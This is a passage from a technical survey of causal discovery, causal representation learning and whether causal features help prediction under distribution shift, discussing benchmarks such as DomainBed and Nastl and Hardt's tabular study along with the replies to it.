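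They then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, the simple algorithm did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS did far worse than before. In real data, variance depends on the choice of units, and switching from metres to millimetres should not reverse the direction of an inferred cause. On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5.

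Rescaling does not fully fix the simulations. In the chain above, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, rising along the causal order. These correlations are the same in any units, so an algorithm could still exploit the pattern.

Later evaluations are also discouraging. *CausalArena* (2026) compares algorithms on ten types of graph. PC scores between 0.25 and 0.35 and NOTEARS between 0.20 and 0.34, close to the 0.27 to 0.31 of the baseline, a regression method called RandomRegress. A neural-network version of NOTEARS does somewhat better, at 0.29 to 0.41. GIES, which is designed to use data from interventions, mostly has the highest scores, between 0.42 and 0.61.

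*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda and Baidya, 2026) uses financial records in which experts had labelled the pairs of variables that are directly related. A simple test of association ranked direct pairs above the others 66% of the time, so the records contain some of the information needed to identify them. Tuned discovery methods recovered less of this information than plain pairwise correlations over time when the researchers ranked the pairs separately for each action, and no more when they ranked them for each outcome. Several assumptions failed measurably. The data had many extreme values, some series behaved almost like random walks, and 40 of the 71 actions had too few instances to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

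A newer approach trains a neural network on many simulated causal models until it can output a graph directly from a dataset. *FoundCause* (2026) includes hidden confounders in its simulations and tests the network on both real and partly simulated benchmarks. Such a network could learn the quirks of its simulator, as NOTEARS in effect did, so results on real systems matter most. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, lists a few real benchmarks with interventions, including the protein data and a set of laboratory devices whose variables a computer can set.

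### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several domains contain more causal information than data from one, because a change between domains acts like an unplanned experiment. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used this idea in a causal discovery method called *invariant causal prediction*. Like the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, it tests every subset of the features (including the empty one) and discards the subsets whose relation to the label differs between domains at, say, the 5% significance level. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues then choose the remaining subset that predicts best, whereas invariant causal prediction reports only the features that belong to every remaining subset.

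Suppose the domains differ only through interventions on the features, and no hidden confounder affects the label. The label's true causal parents then pass the test with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever they pass, every reported feature must be one of them. The method therefore reports no false causes, with 95% confidence, but it may miss true ones.

The chain X₁ → Y → X₂ illustrates both points. Suppose all weights and the noise variances of Y and X₂ are 1, and the variance of X₁ is 1 in one domain and 4 in another.

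| Features | Comparison of the two domains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 and 5 | Fails |
| X₁ | Same relation | Passes |
| X₂ | Slope is 0.67 and 0.83 | Fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | Same relation | Passes |

Only X₁ is in both of the subsets that pass, so the method correctly reports it as a cause. (The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would use X₂ as well, because it improves the prediction.)

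Now suppose X₁ has the same distribution in both domains, and only the effect of Y on X₂ differs. Y then has the same distribution in both, so the empty subset passes. Because no variable belongs to the empty subset, the method reports no causes. This outcome is common, and avoiding it requires the causes themselves to differ between domains by enough to shift the label detectably.

Near-duplicate features have the same effect. If years of smoking and cigarettes bought are almost interchangeable, a subset containing only one of them may pass, so neither is in every passing subset. The method also returns no features if no subset passes, which can happen when the label's own mechanism has changed. In that case the developer at least learns that an assumption is false.

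### When the search itself is infeasible

Testing every subset takes exponential time, and sometimes there may be no fast alternative. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems where the data determine the invariant feature and an exhaustive search finds it from a reasonable number of samples, but no efficient algorithm can.

The proof assumes that it is hard to find a combination of a few features, hidden among many, that predicts the label. Well-known conjectures about hard problems motivate this assumption but do not imply it. Zhou and colleagues add one feature to each such problem, an effect of the label whose strength differs between domains. An algorithm that recovered the invariant combination would also solve the original problem. The result already holds with two domains.

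The title overstates the result a little. In the construction, the unstable feature is easy to spot because its covariance with the label changes between domains, so a developer could drop it. Finding the predictive combination is still hard, but it was already hard before the unstable feature was added. The theorem therefore shows that invariant prediction can be hard because ordinary prediction is hard. It is weaker evidence that removing an unstable feature is hard in itself.

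The results about the domains are probably more useful in practice. In a linear model where the label affects the unstable features differently in each domain, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much these effects differ. Halving the differences therefore quadruples the data required, and if the effects are the same in every domain, no amount of data is enough. If the domains are hospitals, for example, data from a few very different ones can be more useful than data from many similar ones.

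Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which efficient methods work, such as when the unstable features' correlations with the label vary detectably between domains while those of the invariant features do not. A developer can check this by calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every domain. In experiments with 20 features, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. Exhaustive search has to check only 4,845 subsets to choose 4 features out of 20, but would have to check about 10⁴² to choose 40 out of 200.

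### Learning by watching

A model that learns to act from recordings of someone else's actions has the same limits. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a car that learns to drive by imitating a human. Its camera view includes a dashboard light that turns on when the driver brakes. The light is a spurious feature because the driver brakes for a pedestrian, while the light is on because the driver was already braking a moment earlier.

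If 1,000 frames of video contain 10 episodes of braking, each 10 frames long, and the light lags the pedal by one frame, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each episode and the first frame after it ends. The rule therefore agrees with the human in 98% of frames. But a car that follows it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. Putting the imitator in control is an intervention, since it replaces the mechanism that moves the pedal, and the association between light and pedestrian disappears.

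De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in video games and simulated control tasks by including the previous action in the imitator's input. All the imitators predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations than the others to act well, or never did.

Missing information is only part of the problem. The 10 frames in which braking begins contradict the rule, and a learner that also fitted them would respond to pedestrians. But these frames contribute so little to the average error that training can easily fail to fit them. The proposed remedy was to train one policy that could rely on any chosen subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by letting the policy act a few times or by asking the expert.

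A passive learner is not limited to observational data, because the recordings it learns from can include other people's experiments, as Andrew Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in 2023. By imitating an experimenter, it may learn to try things out and act on the results, and can then apply that strategy to causes it has never seen. They trained an agent purely by imitation on records of an expert that first experimented with a small causal system and then used what it had found. The agent then discovered and used causal links that never occurred in its training data. A large language model could also follow experimental strategies after a few examples in its prompt, especially if the examples included explanations.

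This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records contain interventions and the agent performs new ones when it meets a new system. An imitator that could only observe would still generally be unable to infer the effects of interventions.

Text from the internet contains many reported experiments and causal claims that people have already worked out. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the names of the variables in the cause-effect pairs of Mooij and colleagues, and it chose the right direction for 97% of them. That is far above the 63% achieved from the measurements, but GPT-4 was using what it had read, such as that altitude affects temperature, rather than inferring the direction from data. The researchers also found signs that it had memorized part of the benchmark.

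Tasks with made-up objects prevent this kind of recall. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues had language models work out which objects activate a machine by choosing what to place on it, a test that psychologists use with children. The models reliably recognized rules under which any one of several objects could activate the machine. They had much more trouble when two objects had to be present together, even when the evidence was just as good. Human adults show a similar bias, and the researchers suggest that the models may have learned it from their training text. Agents have improved a great deal since the study, so its error rates are probably out of date.

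## Causal representation learning

Every method described so far starts from meaningful variables, such as smoking, disease and shadow. An X-ray file contains only the brightness of each pixel, and no single pixel represents the shadow, which falls on different pixels if the patient stands slightly to the left. Text has the same problem, since two reviewers can express the same opinion without sharing a word. To build a causal model of such data, a developer has to learn the variables as well as the relations between them, which is the goal of *causal representation learning*.

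### The argument for modular representations

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the program. They write an observation as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

where the S are hidden causal variables, or *latents*, and G is an unknown *mixing function* that turns them into pixels. The task is to find an encoder that undoes G, together with the causal graph of the latents. In one of their examples, a finger moves and an object falls as a result. Only one mechanism has changed, but many pixels have, and a change of lighting could alter all of them. If the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is right, a change between domains should look small in the right variables and large in the wrong ones, which gives a learner something to search for.

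They argue that a model built from such variables should need few examples to adapt, because most of its modules still work in a new domain. If hospital B buys new scanners, for instance, a causal model of the clinic has to relearn only P(M=1 | H=B), which can be estimated from a few dozen of hospital B's images. A model that stores P(M) and P(H | M) has to relearn three numbers: the overall share of marked images, the chance that a marked image comes from hospital A, and the chance that an unmarked image does.

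This is an argument, not an experimental result. Schölkopf and colleagues cite work on causal models that should adapt faster than purely predictive ones, but the researchers in that work supplied the variables in advance. Schölkopf and colleagues also don't expect to recover every latent variable. How many variables a method can find, and at what level of detail, depends on which shifts and interventions the data contain.

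### Rotated latents

Suppose two latents determine an X-ray image, the severity of the disease Z₁ and the brightness of the scanner Z₂. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Now define

- Z₁′ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2
- Z₂′ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees. The joint density of Z₁ and Z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin, so the new variables are again independent and normal with variance 1. A model can generate exactly the same images from them by turning the axes back before it draws anything. Yet each new variable mixes severity with brightness, and no number of images shows which pair is the real one. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use a rotation like this to explain why a standard variational autoencoder does not identify its latents. (An autoencoder is a pair of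 neural networks, one of which compresses each image into a few numbers while the other reconstructs the image from them.)

The problem is not special to normal distributions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general impossibility theorem. A representation is *disentangled* if a change in one underlying factor changes only one of its coordinates. Take any two or more independent latents z with a density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). There are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z:

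∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

For latents spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can build such a function by converting each latent to a normal variable with the same percentile, rotating, and converting back. A 45-degree clockwise rotation, for example, moves the point (0.84, 0.50) to (0.76, 0.24). A method trained only on images cannot distinguish a model with latents z from one with latents f(z), so any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. Real data may have structure that narrows the choice, but then the method needs assumptions that match it.

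Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the assumptions built into existing methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets of mostly simple images with known factors, using six settings of each method and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A setting chosen by its score on one dataset did at least as well as a random one 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure with a new seed, but only 54.9% of the time when both the dataset and the measure changed. There seemed to be no way to identify a good model without labels for the true factors.

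Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably make learning more efficient either, measured as a classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples divided by its accuracy after 10,000. The researchers caution that these models were not reliably disentangled to begin with, so results might differ for models trained with some supervision.

### What extra information can recover

Since images alone are not enough, later theorems add information about how the images relate to one another. They all assume that the mixing function maps different latents to different images.

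| Extra information | Main conditions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| An auxiliary variable, such as the hospital or the time | The latents are independent given this variable, and their distributions vary enough with it | Each latent, up to order and rescaling |
| Two views of each object | The views share their content, and every style variable sometimes changes | The content variables, as a block |
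| Interventions on the latents, linear model | One perfect intervention on each latent, plus ordinary data | The latents and their graph |
| Interventions on the latents, any smooth model | Two different perfect interventions on each latent | The latents up to rescaling, and their graph |

**Auxiliary variables.** Hospital records can rule out the rotation above. Suppose disease severity has variance 4 at a second hospital, while brightness still has variance 1. Severity and brightness are independent at both hospitals, but the rotated variables have a correlation of −0.6 at the second. A method that requires independent latents within each hospital therefore rejects them. If only the mean severity differed, the rotated variables would still be independent at both hospitals, and the method could not rule them out.

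*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) presents a general framework of this kind, in which a classifier learns to distinguish real pairs of an observation and its auxiliary variable from pairs with the auxiliary variable shuffled. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the theory to autoencoders. Their theorem requires nk + 1 sufficiently different values of the auxiliary variable for n latents whose distributions each have k adjustable parameters, so two normal latents with changing means and variances require five hospitals. In simulations with five latents, their method had a mean correlation above 0.95 between the true latents and the best-matching learned ones, while ordinary autoencoders failed. They first claimed that the theorem also held for discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error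 in the proof.

Assuming that latents are independent within each hospital is a severe restriction for a causal program, because it excludes latents that influence one another. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) simulates time series with such influences. On these data, the autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues reaches a mean correlation of only 0.23, compared with 0.95 for the paper's own method.

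**Paired views.** Many image models learn by comparing two altered copies of a photograph, for example one cropped and one with different colors. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call whatever the alterations never change *content* and the rest *style*. Content may influence style. The encoder g minimizes

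E[‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²] − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two views and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the representations are. If g depended on style, the two views would get different representations and the first term would rise. The entropy term prevents the opposite failure, in which g gives every image the same representation. The minimum therefore keeps all the information about content and discards the style, though it may scramble the content variables among themselves. A predictor can use a scrambled block perfectly well if the label depends only on content.

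The developer decides what counts as content by choosing the alterations. In tests on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, an encoder trained with small crops alone kept the background color almost perfectly (R² = 1.00). A classifier using this representation identified the object 14% of the time, no better than guessing. When color distortion was added, R² for the background color fell to 0.02 and the classifier was right every time. The clinic's scanner mark would likewise count as content if no alteration ever added or removed it. This approach therefore requires much the same knowledge as a penalty on a known attribute.

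**Interventions.** A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, show with a small example why one latent without an intervention can spoil the result. Call the latents V and W:

- W := N_W
- V := −W + N_V
- X₁ = −2V + 2W
- X₂ = 2V − W

A second domain differs only in the variance of N_W, which falls from 1 to 1/4. Substituting the equation for V gives X₁ = −2N_V + 4W and X₂ = 2N_V − 3W, so a model with two unrelated latents, N_V and W, fits both domains as well as the true model, in which W influences V. A perfect intervention on V distinguishes the two models. It removes the indirect influence of W through V, which changes the weights of W in X₁ and X₂ from 4 and −3 to 2 and −1. The model with unrelated latents cannot reproduce this change because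 its mixing function has to be the same in every domain.

To find the graph, Squires and colleagues compare the inverse covariance matrices of the observations before and after each intervention. The difference has rank 1 if the latent intervened on has no parents and rank 2 otherwise. For the change in W, every entry of the difference is 3, so the rank is 1 and W has no parents. If interventions only weaken or alter the parents' influence, the data are still enough to determine which latents are upstream of which, but not which arrows are direct.

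Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the linearity assumption. For two latents, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough to identify them, except in finely tuned cases. For more latents, they prove that two different interventions on each suffice. The learner doesn't need to know which latent an intervention targets, only which two datasets share a target. The scale of each latent stays arbitrary, so the learned representation can't be used to predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but it does determine how strongly one latent influences another.

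Ordinary differences between hospitals are rarely perfect interventions. A perfect intervention on lung disease would have to make people ill regardless of whether they smoke or breathe dust. Experiments on cells come closer, and Squires and colleagues suggest drugs that each disrupt one cellular mechanism, though they do not expect every drug to be so selective.

### Invariance without causes

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that most of these theorems depend on the same idea, that some property of some latents stays the same across a known group of observations. In paired views, this property is the value of the content variables, and after an intervention, it is the distribution of every variable not downstream of the intervention. An encoder that preserves the property and keeps all the information about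 those latents recovers them as a block. Yao et al. derive 30 earlier results as special cases.

The property does not have to come from a causal process. A simulation demonstrated this with a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, in which Z₂ was replaced with unrelated values while Z₃ still responded to the *old* Z₂, something no real intervention could do. The method still recovered the two latents whose distributions had not changed (R² of 0.86 and 0.87) but not the one whose distribution had (0.07). Learning the graph still requires causal assumptions, such as interventions. But for a developer who only wants stable inputs to a predictor, causal representation learning looks much like the search for stable features in earlier sections, applied to learned variables.

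### A test on a physical device

Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data, where they know the true latents. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers realistic simulated scenes as a compromise between simple synthetic data and real tasks on which nobody can check the latents. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) still uses data with known factors, because annotations of these factors are hard to obtain for real-world datasets.

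In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) use a light tunnel whose true latents are known. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines through two rotating polarizers onto a camera, and sensors record the light along the way. The latents are the three color intensities and the two polarizer angles, all set by the experimenters. An ordinary supervised network can recover all five from the images, so the images contain the necessary information.

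They tested one method from each of three families. The first uses interventions, the second uses several views, and the third uses time series with known intervention targets. To find out why methods failed, they also ran the methods on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions: mean correlation with the true latents | 0.285 | 0.891 |
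| Interventions: errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Time series: R² between each latent and its intended match | 0.092 | 0.120 |

The multiview method had one partial success, recovering the color settings from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the polarizer angles, even though the second view in that test measured the angle almost directly. The image encoder may have missed the individual angles because the light passing through two polarizers depends mainly on the difference between their angles, while the individual angles show up in reflections at the edge of the image.

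The method based on interventions probably failed because it assumes a mixing function without noise, and real cameras are noisy. The other two methods did about as badly on clean simulated data, where Gamella and colleagues cannot rule out poor network architectures or too little data as the cause. They had searched widely for good settings and had help from some of the methods' developers. After talks with Locatello and others, they corrected details of the paper, including a statement about one of the metrics, but the failures stand. A defender can fairly say that the failure of three implementations does not refute any theorem. Gamella and colleagues consider the theory quite advanced and want more effort on making it work. Still, a developer can only use implementations, and this device is far simpler than a chest X-ray.

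### Whether recovery improves prediction

None of those scores measures how well a model predicts in a new domain, and recovering the latents does not guarantee better predictions there. If the label is severity in the earlier example, a linear predictor given the rotated variables can compute (Z₁′ − Z₂′)/√2, which equals Z₁, so it can make the same predictions in every domain as one that uses the true latents. If brightness correlates with the disease in the training data, linear regression will rely on brightness equally whether it is given the true latents or the rotated ones.

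The true latents have other advantages. A developer who sees a separate coordinate for brightness can delete it. With few labelled examples, a method that favors a small number of inputs can find the latent that matters, but rotating a hundred latents could spread the same information over all of them.

Early experiments on disentangled representations gave mixed results. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), Frederik Träuble and colleagues trained thousands of models on images whose factors were correlated, and the representations reproduced the correlations. This is a problem for using disentanglement to remove spurious features, although a few labels could largely correct it. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), Andrea Dittadi and colleagues used pictures of a robot and found that disentanglement predicted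 performance outside the training distribution, but mainly when the encoder had already seen images of that kind. If an encoder encodes a new scanner's images incorrectly, for example, it cannot provide the right latents. In 2021, Milton Montero and colleagues withheld certain combinations of familiar factors during training. Their models reconstructed difficult new combinations poorly, regardless of how disentangled they were and even when given the true factors. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) summarizes the later literature similarly, reporting gains in specific settings but no necessary connection between disentanglement and generalization.

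The most encouraging result on real data comes from Yao and colleagues. They used videos of groups of three ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. A classifier labels each frame, and if it makes different mistakes for treated and untreated ants, the estimated effect is biased. They trained it to minimize

λ · Var(R₁, …, R_K) + Σ R_k

where R_k is the average loss on video k, so that a larger λ penalizes uneven performance across videos. With ordinary training (λ = 0), the average bias was as large as the true effect. With λ = 100, it was 20% of the effect. That figure is the best from a range of values of λ, under one of two ways of choosing which frames to label, and too large a λ made the results worse. The penalty also comes from research on domain generalization, and the experiment did not check whether the network had recovered any latents. It supports the use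 of invariance more than it supports recovery.

Defenders of the program reasonably reply that most of the early negative studies tested methods that learn from images alone, and the impossibility theorem already implies that such methods have no guarantee of finding the right latents. This reply does not answer Montero's test with the true factors. Schölkopf and colleagues also object to judging a model only by its accuracy on a shifted test set, because they want models that support planning and predict the effects of actions. A rotated representation may predict a label perfectly but be little use for working out what would happen if someone changed the scanner without changing the patient.

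## Whether causal predictors generalize better on real data

Causal theory suggests that a model should do better in new domains if it relies on the causes of the label, or on relations that stayed the same across all training domains. Two large experiments have tested this, one on images and one on tabular data, mostly about people. In both, ordinary training on all features did at least as well.

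*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets that each contain several domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models on all the domains but one and tested them on the one left out. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. It averaged 66.0% accuracy across the seven datasets, compared with 67.0% for empirical risk minimization and 67.2% for the best of the nine methods. The version published in 2021 covers fourteen methods and 58,000 trained models. No method beat empirical risk minimization by more than one point, and none of the gains were statistically significant.

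The colored digits are a partial exception, and the only dataset in the suite whose designers made the relation between image and label differ between domains. When the researchers chose each method's settings using data from the test domain, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% on the colored digits and ordinary training scored 58.5%. When they used held-out data from the training domains instead, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. Color helps in the training domains, so a setting that suppresses it looks worse on the held-out data.

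Some newer methods do better on PACS. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the highest average, 87.3%, for a network that combines specialized subnetworks, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for invariant risk minimization.

These results do not show whether causal features generalize badly or the methods failed to find them. People can pick out the causes by hand in tabular data, because the columns have names, but they cannot do this with the pixels of an image.

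### Sorting features by causal role

Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a held-out domain. Models that predict income, for example, are tested on New England after training on the rest of the United States, and models that predict unemployment are tested on people without a high school diploma.

The researchers consulted published studies, government sources and a doctor, and sorted the features into overlapping sets:

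- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, those that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- *Anticausal* features are almost certainly effects of the label, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

For diabetes, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal.

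| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

The strict causal set probably leaves out real causes, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. This matters because the worst-case theorem requires all the causal parents. The arguably causal set probably contains more of the parents but also some effects.

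For each set, they trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings of each and selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The main results come from 42,000 trained models.

### Results on the 16 tasks

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy, both in the training domains and in the new one | 16 of 16 |
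| Arguably causal features did better than causal ones in both | 16 of 16 |
| Models using causal features often just predicted the majority class | 7 of 16 |
| All features lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anticausal features to causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |

The first two rows hold up to the margin of error, so some of the differences may be zero.

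The third row is partly due to the use of accuracy as the metric. At hospital B in the clinic example, smokers have a 17% risk of disease and non-smokers a 2% risk. Smoking is informative, but neither risk reaches 50%, so the most accurate prediction is that everyone is healthy. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so a constant prediction scores only 50%. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy and reached the same conclusions.

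Causal features lost less accuracy than all features in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and there the model just predicted the majority class. A small loss of accuracy is therefore not enough reason to recommend a model. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the loss was about the same for all features as for the arguably causal ones, so the evidence against using only the causal features is much stronger than the evidence against using the broader, arguably causal set.

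To the researchers' surprise, adding anticausal features to the causal ones helped in every task. On their own, anticausal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. The theory of stable blankets helps explain this, because even a stable effect of the label can have an unstable relation to it until the model also accounts for the label's causes.

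Methods that search for causal structure automatically did not do better. Eight tasks had enough training domains for five causal training methods, including invariant risk minimization. None of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms usually found no causes. Invariant causal prediction returned some in one of six tasks, PC in four of 14 and FCI in one of 14. For unemployment, PC chose occupation and weeks worked in the past year as causes, though weeks worked is more plausibly an effect of unemployment.

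Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them for robustness checks, to test whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the results. They removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features per task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of features, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student at a new school will solve a problem in an online learning tool on the first attempt. Every random subset that did better there lacked the column for the skill the problem tested, such as rounding.

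The skill is clearly a cause of success, so this exception doesn't favor causal predictors either. Nastl and Hardt don't explain it. Schools may teach skills at different times, so a problem on rounding could be easy at one school and unfamiliar at another. The material a class has covered would then be a missing cause, like the dust near hospital A.

Nastl and Hardt think the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, but they do not think they have refuted it. They also suggest why using all the features works. If all domains are positive reweightings of one another, they argue, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but not in general. For example, hospitals A and B have the same kinds of patients in different proportions, yet the best guess for a patient with a shadow is "ill" at A, where the chance of illness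 is 77%, and "healthy" at B, where it is 30%. Still, even a large change in probability doesn't affect the best guess unless the probability crosses 50%.

### Causes that shifted

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the features Nastl and Hardt called causal were often unstable. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between predictors that use causal features and predictors that use all features, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changed. The supposedly causal features with large changes included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with memory or sight in the public health insurance task. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt misclassified features or that hidden confounders were present.

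The plots could look like this even without either problem. In theory, P(Y | PA) stays the same given *all* the parents together, but the relation between Y and a single parent can still change. Suppose age and occupation determine income in the same way everywhere. In a state with more well-paid occupations, people of any given age earn more on average, so the relation between age and income still varies by state.

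The choice of domains is also a problem. In the task of predicting high blood pressure, the held-out domain consists of people who are overweight or obese. Obesity raises blood pressure but is not in the strict causal set, so there is little reason to expect the relation between that set and the label to hold in the held-out domain. Adding obesity to the set would not solve this, because models trained only on people of lower weight cannot learn how obesity affects blood pressure.

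This reply works as a defense of the theorem, because the theorem's premises clearly failed in some tasks, but it doesn't give developers a better way to choose features. Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt did not check each feature for stability first. But a developer can only check stability across the training domains, where the causal training methods already look for stable relations. The developer doesn't know whether a feature will be stable in an unseen domain.

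Machlanski and colleagues also point out that measurement noise can make a cause a less useful predictor than a non-cause. For instance, a doctor may learn less about whether a patient has diabetes from a survey that records diet badly than from a reliable record of diabetic complications.

### Hidden confounders and their proxies

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders explain the results. If an unmeasured common cause has a different distribution in the new domain, P(Y|X) changes even when X includes only true causes of Y. A non-causal feature can then improve predictions by acting as a proxy for that missing cause.

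In the clinic example, suppose a developer pools equal numbers of patients from hospitals A and B without recording which hospital each patient came from. The developer then trains one model on smoking alone and another on smoking and the scanner mark. The table compares the share of patients who are ill with the average risk each model predicts.

| Population | Actually ill | Smoking alone | Smoking and mark |
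|---|---|---|---|
| Training pool | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Only a tenth of patients from A | 7.5% | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| New hospital with B's disease rates and A's scanners | 5% | 17.5% | 25.5% |

In the second row, few images carry the mark, which indicates that most patients come from hospital B, so using this spurious feature improves the model's predictions. In the third row, the mark no longer indicates the hospital, and using it makes the predictions worse. Proxies help when the confounder's distribution shifts but do harm when the link between confounder and proxy breaks.

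Reddy and colleagues tested five training methods on eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. These are the average accuracies in the new domains, in percent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
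| VREx (penalizes uneven risk across domains) | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Using all the features worked best for only two of the five methods. This does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, who compared the best tuned models, while these figures average over five random settings. For XGBoost, the most accurate method, adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones gained 6.8 points, and adding the rest gained only 0.3 more. Much of the apparent benefit of non-causal features may therefore come from causes that the strict causal set omitted.

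The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found that P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all differed between domains. A shifting confounder would produce this, but so could a change in the label's own mechanism. Seven of their eight estimates of how much the domain reveals about the label once the features are known are also impossible. They lie between 1.88 and 2.13, but this quantity cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no label.

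Their main theorem has a similar problem. Let φ be a model's representation of the features, Ŷ its prediction, E the domain, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The theorem concerns a hidden confounder that affects both the features and the label, in cases where the features are all causes of the label or all effects of it. It states that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

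In general, the first term on the right should be I(φ; Y), without the condition on E. The theorem therefore holds only if the features are exactly as informative about the label within domains as in the pooled data. The proof combines two inequalities that can both be true only when these two quantities are equal. Simpson's paradox provides counterexamples in which Y rises with X inside every domain, but differences between domains cancel out the trend. X can then be informative within each domain and useless in the pooled data.

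The basic argument about proxies does not depend on this theorem. It explains why the causal theorem did not apply, but it also supports Nastl and Hardt's practical conclusion. If hidden confounding is as common as Reddy and colleagues believe, developers should usually collect more informative features rather than restrict themselves to known causes.

### Benchmarks without reversals

Another reply is that the tests were too easy. In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If spurious features did serious damage in these benchmarks, some models that used them should do well in the training domains and badly in the new one.

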